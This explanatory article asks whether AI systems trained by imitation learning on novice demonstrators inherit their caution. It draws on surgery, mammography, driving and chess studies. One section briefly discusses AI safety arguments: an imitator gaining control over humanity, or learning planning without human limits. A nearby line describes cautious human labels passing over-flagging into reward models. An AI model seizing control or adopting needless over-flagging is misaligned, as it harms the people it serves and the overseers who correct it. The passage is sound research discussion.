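# Does Caution Transfer When AI Imitates Novices Rather Than Experts?

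## Imitation learning and what counts as caution

Imitation learning trains an AI system on recordings of people doing a task. Sensors or software log what each person could observe and what they did, and a model learns to respond to similar observations in a similar way. Researchers call the people demonstrators and the trained system an imitator or, in robotics, a policy, meaning a rule that maps what a machine observes to what it does. The usual definition assumes that demonstrators are skilled. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025), for example, describes learning from "proficient agents", collectively called the expert. That definition excludes novices, people with little skill at the task, but the same training procedure can be used on recordings of them.

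A learner driver at a junction waits for a gap of nine seconds where a practiced driver would take one of six. She also judges speed badly, so she sometimes pulls out in front of a van that is closer than she thought. If an engineer trains a system on recordings of a thousand drivers like her, it might learn both habits. It might instead learn only the long waits, which would make it slow and fairly safe, or only the misjudgments, which would make it worse than the drivers it learned from.

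### Behavioral cloning step by step

Behavioral cloning, the most widely used form of imitation learning, treats imitation as prediction. The engineer first divides every recording into moments and stores each as a pair, the observation $o$ (say, the camera image and the car's speed) and the action $a$ (pedals and steering). A thousand drivers who each drive for an hour, sampled ten times a second, yield 36 million pairs. The engineer then picks a model, typically a neural network, whose behavior depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, written $\theta$. The engineer also picks a loss, a single number that grows as the model's outputs depart from the recorded actions. Training repeatedly adjusts $\theta$ to reduce the loss. The result is a rule that maps situations to actions, so the cloned car responds to the traffic in front of it. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) points out that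 such a rule differs from a replay of any one performance.

Han, Vanniasinghe and colleagues (2025), in *Ratatouille*, a study of robots that move among pedestrians, set the two usual losses side by side. Where the actions are separate choices, such as "wait" and "go", the loss is the negative log-likelihood:

$$L_{\text{NLL}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid o_i)$$

Here $N$ is the number of pairs, $o_i$ and $a_i$ are the observation and the action in pair $i$, $\pi_\theta(a_i \mid o_i)$ is the probability the model gives the recorded action after that observation, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm. If the learners wait 80% of the time and go 20% of the time at a certain gap size, a model that gives waiting a probability of 0.8 has an average loss of 0.50 there. A model that gives waiting a probability of 0.99 has an average loss of 0.93, because every driver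 who goes adds a large term. Given enough data and a flexible enough model, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often the demonstrators take each action. The trained model therefore keeps a minority habit, careful or careless, at roughly the rate the demonstrators show it.

Where the actions are quantities, such as speed or steering angle, the usual loss is the squared error:

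$$L_{\text{SE}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert a_i - \pi_\theta(o_i)\rVert^2$$

Now $\pi_\theta(o_i)$ is one predicted action, a short list of numbers, and the squared double bars mean the sum of the squared differences between the predicted and recorded numbers. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) shows that minimizing this loss amounts to maximizing likelihood under a Gaussian distribution. Minimizing the loss therefore assumes that the actions people take in a given situation scatter in a bell curve around one central value.

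Suppose half the drivers at a junction hold the car still and half cross at 6 meters per second. An imitator that minimizes squared error will choose 3 meters per second, a slow roll into traffic that nobody demonstrated. *Behavior Transformers* (2022) proposes a model to address this weakness by representing several distinct actions for the same situation. Averaging can also help through the clean-up effect, in which inconsistent mistakes cancel out and the imitator performs better than its demonstrators.

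Both losses use only the action that the person took. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis give the example of a vehicle at a crossroad, where the imitator receives only the choice "turn right", whereas a model trained on another model's full output would receive something like 80% right and 20% left. The data therefore look the same for a driver who was sure about waiting and one who almost went. Pooling data from a thousand drivers shows how often they chose each action, but a frequency of 80% could mean that every driver was unsure, or that 800 were sure of one action and 200 of the other.

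### How small errors grow over a run

Supervised learning assumes that a model will see the same kinds of cases in use as in training. An imitator violates this assumption because its own actions affect what it observes next. Suppose the cloned car stops half a meter further over the line than any learner did. The camera view now differs from everything in the training data, so the next prediction is less reliable, and the next action may take the car even further out. This mismatch between training and use is called distribution shift. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) call the resulting growth in error the compounding error problem.

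The classic bound appears in Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*:

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

$T$ is the number of steps in a run. $J(\pi)$ is the imitator's expected total cost, with each step costing between 0 and 1, and $J(\pi^*)$ is the demonstrator's. The error rate $\varepsilon$ is the probability that the imitator's action differs from the demonstrator's in situations the demonstrator met. The bound contains $T^2$ because the imitator has a chance of about $\varepsilon$ of making its first mistake at each of $T$ steps, and after that it may go wrong at every remaining step, of which there are at most $T$. With 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the bound allows 10 units of extra cost, compared with 0.1 if mistakes didn't compound.

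That is a worst case, and how large the error gets depends on the kind of action. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that cloning with the log-likelihood loss can remove the dependence on run length, provided that the total reward over a run stays within a fixed range and that the class of candidate models contains the demonstrator's behavior without being too large. But for continuous actions such as steering, Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the error of a smooth, deterministic imitator can grow exponentially with the length of the run, even in a system that settles down by itself after a disturbance.

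These bounds compare the imitator's performance with its demonstrator's, and Foster and colleagues explicitly do not assume that the demonstrator performs well. The theory therefore applies unchanged to novices, but it guarantees only that the imitator's performance will be close to theirs.

DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), the standard remedy for compounding errors, can lose its advantage when the demonstrators are novices. In this method, from Ross and colleagues, the engineer runs the imitator, asks the demonstrator what the right action would have been in each situation it reached, adds the answers to the data and trains again. The extra cost is then about $uT\varepsilon$ instead of $T^2\varepsilon$. Here $\varepsilon$ is measured in the imitator's own situations, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards.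 A skilled driver keeps $u$ small by recovering quickly, but if a novice cannot recover, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the extra cost again grows with $T^2$.

Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that plain cloning works when the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of possible situations. This may favor novices, because a thousand wobbling learners probably cover more of the road than a thousand experts. However, the theorem still requires demonstrators who correct their own wobbles.

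### Four things that look like caution

Caution, in the sense that matters for safety, means giving up speed or reward to make a bad outcome less likely. A recording contains only behavior, not this trade-off, and at least four kinds of recorded behavior look cautious.

The plainest form of caution is choosing the safer option. A learner driver, for example, lets a six-second gap in traffic pass and takes a nine-second one. This choice depends on an observation, the size of the gap, and cloning fits that kind of relation well. But the data may omit the reason for the choice. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) gives the example of a hazard that makes a driver brake but is missing from the imitator's data. If the learner driver let the gap pass because of a child at the curb, outside the camera's view, the data contain a refusal with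 no visible cause. The model may link the refusal to something else in the picture, or become slightly more likely to refuse any six-second gap.

Moving slowly shows up as small numbers in the speed channel across thousands of pairs. Slowness may be the easiest of the four to copy using squared error, because the average of many slow speeds is also slow. But it is a poor guide to safety, since a car that takes four seconds to cross a lane instead of two spends twice as long in the path of traffic. We therefore need a separate word, hesitation, for delay or slow movement, whether or not it makes anything safer.

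A pause appears in the data as a run of nearly identical image-action pairs in which the action is "stay". If each wait lasts five seconds and is sampled ten times a second, the data contain 49 "stay" entries for each "go". Suppose the model receives only the current image, and the image does not show why the wait should end. A system that always takes the most probable action then never leaves the junction. One that picks actions at random according to their probabilities leaves after five seconds on average, at a moment unrelated to the traffic. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019) calls this the inertia problem, where a stopped car in the training data nearly always stays stopped.

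Training can exaggerate the pauses in demonstrations, and engineers who run into this may cut the pauses out before training begins. *Exploiting Policy Idling for Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) describes filtering very small movements from a robot's training data, and *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) describes trimming the idle stretch before a robot arm first moves.

Asking for help or expressing doubt requires someone to receive it. When a learner driver asks her instructor "Can I go?", a log of pedals and steering does not record the question, and the cloned car could not ask it anyway unless the engineer had given it a way to. In text, hedges such as "probably" or "I am not sure" are words like any others, so cloning copies them directly. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026), which deals with language models that operate websites, notes that the standard loss gives every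 token (a word or piece of a word) in a response equal weight, whether it belongs to the action or to filler. The copied hedge then marks a place where the demonstrator was unsure, which may not be where the model itself is weak.

Engineers can add a rule for when a robot should stop or ask for help, so that a demonstrator doesn't have to show it. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, describe one such system, ThriftyDAgger, which calls a person when several versions of the policy disagree or when the estimated chance of finishing the task is low. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) adds a stopping rule for an imitator whose surroundings respond differently from those in training.

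### Two expectations about what carries over

One expectation is that a system that imitates a demonstrator will also pick up the demonstrator's restraint. In *Against mimicry*, an essay on the technical explanation website Arbital, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes a "copycat" system that predicts what its user would do and does that. Its main attraction is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do", so nobody has to define carefulness. Han and colleagues give a practical version of this idea, that a cloned policy implicitly captures its demonstrator's social norms. For example, if a thousand learner drivers never overtake on blind bends, their demonstrations contain many examples of not overtaking there.

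Cohen and Hutter apply the argument to an extreme case in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, they reason, so a system that did so would be a very poor imitation of a human, and training for close imitation works against that outcome. A commenter objected that people may have lacked the ability rather than the wish. The same objection applies to the learner driver, who may take corners slowly because she cannot take them fast. If so, the engineer can infer little from her slowness about what she would do with quicker reactions.

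Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, prove that if an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in charge throughout, its probability stays bounded when their imitator acts instead. The imitator keeps several candidate models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible candidate assigns to it. For example, if one plausible candidate assigns 0.30 to going and 0.70 to waiting, and another assigns 0.05 to going and 0.95 to waiting, the imitator goes with probability 0.05, waits with probability 0.70, and hands the decision back to the demonstrator with the remaining 0.25. Much of the safety comes from handing back, which plain cloning lacks. If the demonstrators often pull out in front of vans, that event isn't unlikely, so the theorem gives no protection against it.

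The opposite expectation is that an imitator copies the visible act, mistakes included, but not the doubt behind it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example. A network learns to brake from images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light alone predicts most of the braking, so the network can reach a low loss by relying on it. On the road, the system brakes only when the light is already on. The training data included every time the driver braked, but the network did not learn to respond to the causes, such as a pedestrian in the road.

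A person may plan only a few steps ahead, or cap how much any outcome can matter, and *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* suggests that an imitator could learn the planning without these limits. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that in new situations, an imitator whose predictions reflect its uncertainty must give some probability to actions the demonstrator would never take, because it has too little information to rule them out. They propose a stricter motto, "Don't do anything I mightn't do", which forbids an action unless the demonstrator would clearly have considered it possible.

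Christiano's Arbital essay ends up arguing against simply copying a person. Suppose a person stacks blocks successfully 95% of the time, in about three seconds, and the pile collapses the other 5%. A robot needs ten seconds to stack them, but it can fail just as the person does. The trainer wants the robot to succeed slowly, but the person never does that, so by several natural measures of similarity, the robot imitates the person best by failing every time.

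The right amount of caution depends on the abilities of whoever is acting, which seems the most serious difficulty with inheriting caution from novices. A nine-second gap may suit a learner driver's reactions, but a car trained to imitate a thousand learners might have poorer sensors and need twelve seconds, which none of them demonstrated.

There is good reason to expect an imitator to inherit a demonstrator's restraint when the restraint is an action, its cause is visible in the observation, and the situation is familiar. The case weakens quickly as these conditions fail, which they do most obviously for doubt the demonstrator keeps private.

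### Why it matters for data from ordinary people

The question applies well beyond robots, although few systems are called "imitation learners". Christiano (2016), in *How common is imitation?*, argues that imitation is a dominant way of training, with object recognition systems copying human labelers and translation systems copying human translators. Fine-tuning a language model on example answers is also behavioral cloning. It uses the same log-likelihood loss, and the same argument about compounding errors applies, as *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* explains for web tasks.

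A rater who is unsure about a post may mark it "harmful" to be on the safe side, and the label looks the same as one from a rater who was certain. A reward model, which learns from human comparisons to score answers, can then carry this cautious labeling into the training of other systems.

An engineer cannot keep the caution and remove the mistakes by sorting the recordings on how the driving looks. Discarding slow, halting demonstrations as poor-quality data would remove the learner who waited nine seconds and keep the one who pulled out briskly in front of the van.

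## Are the novices cautious, or only less able?

A learner driver who waits for a nine-second gap in traffic may be giving up time for safety, or she may need nine seconds because she is slow to pull away. An imitator can't learn caution from demonstrators who never had it, so an engineer should find out which explanation is right before training one. Researchers in surgery, radiology and driving have often compared novices with experts on identical tasks, and engineers can apply the same methods to recorded demonstrations.

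### Pauses in surgery

Surgery is a good place to look for careful hesitation because a wrong cut can injure the patient and motion tracking records every pause. In *Motion analysis for better understanding of psychomotor skills in laparoscopy* (2020), Ebina, Abe and colleagues asked 45 people, mostly urologists, to clear the tissue around a pig's aorta inside a training box, closing each blood vessel they met with a clip and then cutting it. The group included 15 novices who had done fewer than ten keyhole operations, 18 experts who had done at least 50, and 12 people in between. The study counted an instrument as idle when its tip moved at less than half a centimeter per second.

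| Median | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the task | 38 min | 16 min |
| Scissors idle | 13.0% | 7.6% |
| Clip applier idle | 19.4% | 11.1% |
| Share of the clip applier's path that lay 2–4 cm from the aorta | 29.0% | 18.3% |
| Distance the scissors traveled | 35.8 m | 15.4 m |
| Left-hand forceps idle | 55.9% | 57.6% |

Ebina and colleagues suggest that the novices' clip applier was hovering near the artery while they decided where to close the clip. That looks like caution before an act that is hard to undo. But the novices' scissors traveled more than twice as far as the experts', which care does not easily explain. Idle time did not differ significantly between the groups for the left hand, or for either hand in two suturing tasks. Some of the pauses may not have been the novices' own choice, since the person holding the camera talked participants through the steps if they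 got stuck.

A surgeon may hold an instrument still for at least four reasons. The surgeon may be planning the next move, may be unsure what the tissue is, may have lost track of the instrument on a flat screen, or may know what to do and be checking once more first. Only the last is clearly caution. Constable, Shum and Clark (2024), in *Enhancing surgical performance in cardiothoracic surgery with innovations from computer vision*, say only that idle time "may represent" planning or decision-making.

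Some of the novices' slowness appears even when there is no tissue to injure. In *Action-related eye measures to assess surgical expertise*, Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2021) had people move a small plastic cylinder between dishes with a surgical grasper. The 12 novices took 40.3 seconds on average and the five experts 21.3. The experts looked away from the old target just as the tool began to move, while the novices looked away about 0.3 seconds later. This delay suggests poor hand-eye coordination.

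Results from real operations are similar but less clear. *Fundamental kinematic indicators predict surgical expertise and clinical outcomes in robot-assisted surgery* (Ueki, Hara and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 98 prostate removals by 16 surgeons. It focused on the stage where the surgeon sews the bladder back to the urethra. Certified instructors took 45.5 minutes on average and the other surgeons 67.8. The other surgeons' right hands were nearly still for 14.9% of the time, against 11.5% for the instructors. However, a surgeon who stops to think would presumably rest both hands, and both hands were at their stillest together about equally often in the two groups (4.4% and 4.7% of the time). That measure compares each hand with its own usual speed, so it would not detect a surgeon who was slow throughout.

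The extra time did not make the operations visibly safer either. There was no detectable difference in blood loss or leaks at the join, although with only five leaks in all, the study could easily have missed a difference. The slower surgeons were also not beginners. They averaged 22 years of experience, and one of them performed 16 of the group's 30 operations.

The clearest evidence against novices spending more of their time hesitating comes from a simulator. *Surgical gestures can be used to assess surgical competence in robot-assisted surgery* (Olsen, Svendsen and colleagues, 2024) compared 11 novices with nine experienced surgeons on three parts of a prostate removal. The novices took longer, 1,150 seconds against 675, but both groups were idle for about 62% of the time. The novices' pauses were longer, at 21 seconds each against 15. Behavioral cloning would therefore get roughly the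 same proportion of "stay" pairs from either group's recordings, but the novices' would come in longer runs.

Olsen and colleagues also noticed that in one of the dissections, the experienced surgeons did most of their work to control bleeding early, whereas the novices did it throughout. They suggest that the experienced surgeons were preventing bleeding and the novices were stopping it as it occurred. If so, the experienced surgeons were the more cautious group, and they did not show their caution by pausing.

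### Separating ability from readiness to raise an alarm

Pauses are ambiguous partly because nobody knows how long they should have been. Tasks with a right answer allow a sharper test using signal detection theory, which analyzes yes-or-no decisions made on uncertain evidence.

Suppose a radiologist looks at a mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast, and forms some level of suspicion. Images from healthy women produce suspicion that scatters in a bell curve around a low value, and images from women with cancer produce a second bell curve around a higher one. The curves overlap. The radiologist flags every image above some threshold, so moving the threshold down catches more cancers and also sends more healthy women for further tests. *Discriminability*, written $d'$, is the distance between the centers of the two curves, and it measures ability. The *decision threshold*, written $c$, is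 the position of the cutoff relative to the midpoint between them. The simple version, which *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* sets out, assumes that both curves have the same width:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

$H$ is the hit rate, the share of cancers flagged, and $F$ is the false-alarm rate, the share of healthy women flagged. The function $z$ converts a share into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the mean, so $z(0.50)$ is 0 and $z(0.84)$ is about 1. A reader with a negative $c$ is quick to flag cancer.

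Molins, Macià and colleagues (2008), in *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms*, gave the same 200 mammograms, 30 of them from women with cancer, to 21 radiologists who read mammograms routinely and seven who did so infrequently or were still in training. Sensitivity (the share of women with cancer correctly flagged) was 84% for the non-routine readers and 85% for the routine readers. Specificity (the share of healthy women correctly cleared) was 56% for the non-routine readers and 66% for the routine readers. At first sight, the non-routine readers seem more cautious, since they sent about ten more healthy women in every hundred for further tests.

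From the raw counts, the non-routine readers flagged 177 of 210 cancer readings and 518 of 1,189 healthy ones, so $H$ is 0.843 and $F$ is 0.436. The corresponding $z$ values are 1.006 and −0.162, which gives:

$$d' = 1.006 + 0.162 = 1.17, \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}(1.006 - 0.162) = -0.42$$

For the routine readers, the same calculation gives a $d'$ of 1.44 and a $c$ of −0.31. So the non-routine readers were less able and had a somewhat lower threshold.

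The share of the extra false alarms due to lower ability, rather than to flagging more readily, depends on what "equally cautious" means for a less able reader. One definition is having the same $c$. A reader with the lower ability and the routine readers' $c$ would flag 39.0% of healthy women. By this definition, lower ability accounts for 5.0 of the 9.6 extra percentage points, and flagging more readily accounts for the other 4.6.

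But $c$ doesn't directly measure caution in the sense of how many false alarms a reader will accept to avoid missing a cancer. A reader who keeps that trade-off fixed will flag an image once the evidence reaches a fixed likelihood ratio, $\beta$. This is the probability of that level of suspicion if the woman has cancer, divided by its probability if she is healthy. With two equal bell curves, $\beta = e^{c\,d'}$. It is 0.61 for the non-routine readers and 0.65 for the routine ones, so their trade-offs are nearly the same. A reader with the lower ability and a $\beta$ of 0.65 would flag 41.7% of healthy women. On this measure, lower ability explains nearly eight of the 9.6 points, and a greater willingness to flag images explains less than two.

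The non-routine readers seem to have been less able rather than more cautious. They raised more false alarms than the routine readers but caught no more cancers, so the extra alarms added no safety.

Molins and colleagues' data also contain a comparison that does look like a difference in caution. Among the routine readers, those under 45 flagged more healthy women than their older colleagues, but they missed fewer cancers too:

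| Readers | Cancers flagged | Healthy women flagged | $d'$ | $c$ | $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-routine | 84% | 44% | 1.17 | −0.42 | 0.61 |
| Routine | 85% | 34% | 1.44 | −0.31 | 0.65 |
| Routine, under 45 | 90% | 42% | 1.48 | −0.54 | 0.45 |
| Routine, over 45 | 81% | 32% | 1.35 | −0.21 | 0.76 |

The two age groups had similar ability but quite different thresholds, so an imitator trained on the younger readers' decisions would have some extra caution to copy. Training on the seven non-routine readers instead would mostly give it extra noise.

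These figures are rough. They pool readers who differ from one another, and seven people are too few to distinguish a $\beta$ of 0.61 from one of 0.65. The sample was also harder to read than one from ordinary screening, because the screening program had earlier recalled 60 of the 170 healthy women by mistake.

Missing information can also make novices look cautious. *Added Value of a Previous Exam Comparison* (Fleury and Ayres, 2024) compared a radiologist with five years' experience to one with 20. Without earlier images, the less experienced reader asked for further assessment in 9.3% of cases and the more experienced one in 7.1%. The gap mostly closed when both could see the women's previous mammograms. With only one reader at each level, this is closer to an anecdote than a finding, but it suggests an easy way to check whether novices are cautious, which is to give them the missing information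 and see if they still raise more alarms.

### Beginners who take more risk

Novices can also be less cautious than experts, and this may depend on how long they have been doing the task. In *Overconfidence among beginners*, Sanchez and Dunning (2018) ran six studies, four of which had people learn tasks such as diagnosing invented "zombie diseases" from symptoms. The beginners weren't overconfident at first, but after a few cases they had enthusiastically formed error-filled theories of how the task worked, and their confidence far exceeded their performance. Their confidence then leveled off while their performance slowly improved. Confidence is not the same as risk-taking, though *The psychology of being a beginner*, a review, links the two.

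New drivers describe something similar. Day, Thompson and colleagues (2018), in *Why do drivers become safer over the first three months of driving?*, interviewed 13 people aged 17 to 19 about one, two and three months after they passed the British driving test. In the first interviews, some described waiting at junctions far longer than they needed to. One feared stalling in front of another car and would "sit there for massive gaps". This counts as caution, but it came from poor clutch control and faded as control improved. All 13 reported driving faster over time, and they came to accept smaller gaps.

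Rowe, Stride and colleagues (2022), in *Why are newly qualified motorists at high crash risk?*, found the same pattern in a survey of 1,456 British drivers who had held a license for less than six months. Those who had held their license longer reported a riskier driving style and more confidence, but fewer skill deficits. Crash risk falls steeply over the same months. New drivers therefore seem to be most careful when their crash risk is highest, and their gain in skill seems to outweigh their loss of care. The survey compared different people at one time and relied on self-reports, so it can't show whether individuals change.

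Hesitancy does not seem to protect new drivers much. TRL, a British transport research organization, followed new drivers for three years after their test and allowed for how far they drove. Fast driving, impatience, inattentiveness and a willingness to break rules were all associated with accidents. Hesitancy was not associated with either more or fewer accidents.

A novice's slowness to act can itself be dangerous. In a brain-imaging study, *The neural basis of hazard perception differences between novice and experienced drivers*, novices took an average of 3.58 seconds to respond to a developing hazard, while experienced drivers took 1.32. According to *Effects of hazard types on drivers' risk rating and hazard response*, many studies find that novices look at the hazard about as early as experienced drivers do, so much of the delay comes after they have seen it. In a log of pedal use,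 this slowness to act would appear as late braking.

Researchers disagree about whether the delay comes from low ability or a high threshold. *Effects of Driving Experience and Hazard Types on Hazard Detection* (2019) tested 35 novice and 35 experienced drivers and traced slow responses to strict thresholds, meaning that drivers wanted more evidence before calling something a hazard. Ventsislavova, Gugliotta and colleagues, in *What happens when drivers face hazards on the road?*, found a difference in ability instead. They showed 143 drivers in Spain film clips that stopped just before a possible hazard developed. In some clips the driver filming had gone on to brake or swerve, and in others a similar scene had come to nothing. Novices, defined as drivers within eight years of passing their test, had a sensitivity ($d'$) of 0.35, compared with 1.60 for experienced drivers, but the groups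 did not differ in response threshold ($\beta$). Neither study found novices more willing than experienced drivers to report a hazard.

Ventsislavova and colleagues also asked drivers what they would do next. Novices chose an evasive maneuver, such as gradual braking, in 61% of clips on average, and experienced drivers in 75%. This difference could again reflect ability, since a driver who has not noticed a hazard has no reason to brake. But experienced drivers also chose the maneuver more often in clips where nothing happened, even though experienced drivers without serious driving offenses reported a hazard in only 19% of those clips, against 47% for comparable novices. The experienced drivers were choosing to slow down without having identified a hazard, which is about the clearest example of caution in these studies.

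It is harder to say how much of young drivers' risk is deliberate. In *Young novice drivers*, McKnight analyzed descriptions of more than 2,000 crashes involving drivers aged 16 to 19. The great majority of the non-fatal ones came from errors such as poor attention, poor visual search and driving too fast for the conditions. *HazAPP* attributes over 45% of novice crashes to a failure to anticipate and respond to a hazard. These findings suggest inability, but young drivers also brake hard, start rapidly and turn sharply four to five times as often as adults. *Measuring Risky Driving Behavior Using an mHealth Smartphone App* attributes this to either poor speed control or deliberately erratic driving.

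A randomized trial gives some evidence that choice plays a part. In *In-Vehicle Feedback With or Without Parent Communication Training and Teenage Driving Behaviors*, teenagers who received feedback on their driving, and whose parents were trained to talk to them about it, had 77.7 risky events per 1,000 miles, compared with 101.3 in the control group. Feedback alone brought no improvement, with 106.3 events. Conversations with a parent probably affect a teenager's willingness to drive gently more than her ability to, although some parents may also have coached their teenagers.

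### What to measure before training

The checks below work for any task where an engineer can record choices and outcomes, whether the novices steer a robot arm, operate a crane simulator or label posts.

1. **Use cases with a known answer, including harmless ones that look dangerous.** Give novices and experts the same cases and the same information. Without the harmless cases there is no false-alarm rate, and without that there is no way to separate ability from threshold.
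2. **Calculate $d'$ and $\beta$ for each person.** In the driving task, refusing a gap counts as the alarm. Extra caution appears as a lower $\beta$, meaning more false alarms and fewer misses than someone of the same ability with a higher threshold would have. More false alarms with just as many misses points to lower ability.
3. **Compare safety margins with what each person can do.** Suppose the learner driver takes a nine-second gap and needs seven seconds to clear the lane, while a practiced driver takes a six-second gap and needs three. The learner waits for the longer gap but leaves herself two seconds to spare, and the practiced driver leaves three.
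4. **Change the stakes and leave the movements alone.** People can shift their threshold when the costs of errors change, so a cautious surgeon should slow down more near an artery than near a piece of rubber in the same position. If the pauses are as long when a mistake costs nothing, they probably come from lack of skill.
5. **Check whether pausing helps.** Compare error rates after long and short pauses in cases of equal difficulty. Without that matching, pauses will look harmful, because hard cases produce both hesitation and mistakes.

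The engineer should take these measurements at the same stage of learning that the training recordings will cover, since a new driver's caution can fade within weeks.

If the novices' $\beta$ is no lower than the experts' and their margins are no wider, they have no more caution to pass on than the experts do. If their pauses also don't lengthen as the stakes rise, and errors are no rarer after a long pause, their hesitation contains no detectable caution. Either conclusion requires enough people and cases to rule out a difference large enough to matter. An engineer who reaches the second conclusion has no safety reason to keep the pauses in the training data.

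## Recording hesitation and the reasons for it

An imitator can copy a pause only if the recording includes the pause as something to predict and the imitator's inputs show when one is due. Useful hesitation can be lost if either condition fails. Chess shows the first kind of loss most clearly, because game websites record the moves and clock times of millions of players and also measure their skill.

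### Thinking time as something to predict

Maia, a chess program released in 2020, learned to imitate people from examples that each paired a position with the move a person made there. A beginner who thinks for forty seconds and then loses a knight produces the same pair as one who loses it instantly. A program trained on these pairs will learn the mistake but not the hesitation, which the data doesn't record, so it moves as soon as its calculation ends.

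*Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) describes Allie, a model trained to imitate human players on 91 million blitz games, in which each player usually has three to five minutes for the whole game. From the moves so far and both players' ratings, Allie predicts the probability of each possible next move, how many seconds a person would think before moving, and the result of the game. Allie treats resigning as one of the possible moves.

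Allie's most probable move matched the person's 55.7% of the time, compared with 51.6% for Maia. Its predicted thinking times correlated with the real ones at 0.70. It resigned in 86.4% of the positions where the person resigned, and in 0.1% of those where the person played on. Resigning is a rare decision to stop, and Allie could learn it because its set of actions included resignation.

Allie's weak point was its loss for thinking time, the squared error. Suppose that in some position 80% of players reply after one second and 20% think for 21 seconds. A model that minimizes squared error will again predict the average, $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 21 = 5$ seconds, which is too long for the quick players and far too short for the slow ones. Allie showed signs of both errors. Its predictions tended to be shorter than the times people took, which Zhang and colleagues attributed to most blitz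 moves taking under five seconds. But opponents also complained that it sometimes thought for a long time when there was only one reasonable move.

*Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (Dziwniel and Lu, 2026) replaces the single number with a distribution. Its model divides thinking time into 121 one-second bins and assigns each a probability, as it does for moves. In the example, it would learn to put 0.8 on one second and 0.2 on 21. An imitator that samples from those probabilities would usually reply after one second, sometimes after 21, and never after five. The model also computes a separate distribution for every legal move, so it can predict a fast recapture and a slow sacrifice in the same position. When the predicted time did not depend on the move, the average error rose from 2.33 to 3.75 seconds.

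Dziwniel and Lu also gave the model the clock. They trained two versions, one of which received the time limits, both players' remaining time and the pace of recent moves, and compared their predictions on about 1.5 million positions from May 2026:

| Share of the player's time left | People's average thinking time | Predicted with the clock | Predicted without the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 50% | 4.5 s | 4.3 s | 5.2 s |
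| 20–50% | 4.5 s | 4.3 s | 5.5 s |
| 5–20% | 2.4 s | 2.5 s | 4.2 s |
| Under 5% | 1.2 s | 1.3 s | 3.1 s |

When players had almost no time left, the version without the clock as an input predicted that they would think for about three seconds, but they took one. An imitator that paced itself by these predictions would hesitate where its demonstrators did not, only because it lacked that input.

The clock mattered less for the choice of move. It raised the share of matching moves from 55.5% to 56.2% overall, and from 56.6% to 59.1% when under 5% of the time was left. The overall gain was 0.6 percentage points for players rated 1200 to 1500 and 0.9 for those rated 2100 to 2500. Dziwniel and Lu suggest that stronger players respond to the clock more systematically.

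Time pressure also explained some of the mistakes. People blundered in 11.6% of the most time-pressed positions, compared with 11.4% for the version with the clock and 9.5% for the version without it. When Dziwniel and Lu gave the version with the clock a false reading of ample time on the same boards, its blunder rate fell to 9.0%. An engineer who records the pressure on demonstrators may therefore be able to get their unhurried behavior from the imitator later. Pooling hurried and unhurried play without recording the clock removes that option.

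This model predicted resignations less accurately than Allie did. It identified 45% of real resignations, and only 29% of the resignations it predicted were real. The two tests are not equivalent, since this one included faster games. Players resigned in only 0.5% of the test positions, so even a false-alarm rate of about 0.5% produces more false predictions of resignation than correct ones. Predicting any rare act of stopping or asking for help will have the same problem.

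*Otter* (Kumar S, 2026) describes a model that takes the clock and the last 20 moves as inputs but has no output for thinking time, so it can learn how people move in a hurry but not how long they think before moving. Its most probable move matched the player's 55.2% of the time overall, ranging from 49.5% for players rated below 1100 to 57.4% for those rated 1900 to 1999. Beginners are evidently harder to predict, but adding the clock improved the match by 2.1 percentage points even for them. The model still underpredicted their blunders.

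A copied pause is only an imitation of thinking unless the system does something with the time. Allie does, since it explores more possible continuations when it predicts that a person would think for longer:

$$N = \lfloor c \cdot t \rfloor$$

Here $t$ is the predicted thinking time in seconds, $c$ is a constant that sets the average number of explorations to 50 per move, and the brackets mean rounding down. Allie matched the moves of players rated 2300 and above better with this search than without it. A robot could use novices' hesitation in the same way, by taking a second camera image or checking its plan wherever a person would have paused.

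### Reasons that stay in the demonstrator's head

More of the reason for an action is hidden in physical tasks than in chess, where the board and the clock are on the screen. In *Qualitative Reconstruction of Control Skill* (1997), Bratko had eight students learn to balance a simulated pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right with a fixed force. One of them, Andrej Zalar, later trained an imitator on two ten-second recordings of his own runs. The imitator's inputs were the cart's current position and speed and the pole's current angle and rate of rotation.

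The imitator performed the task well, but not in Zalar's style. Zalar typically pushed in one direction for five to eight time steps before reversing. The imitator reversed almost as often as it could, about five times as often as he did. Bratko attributes the difference to operators pursuing one goal for a while and then switching to another, and says the goal "only exists in the operator's brain". An imitator whose only input is the present state cannot identify the active goal.

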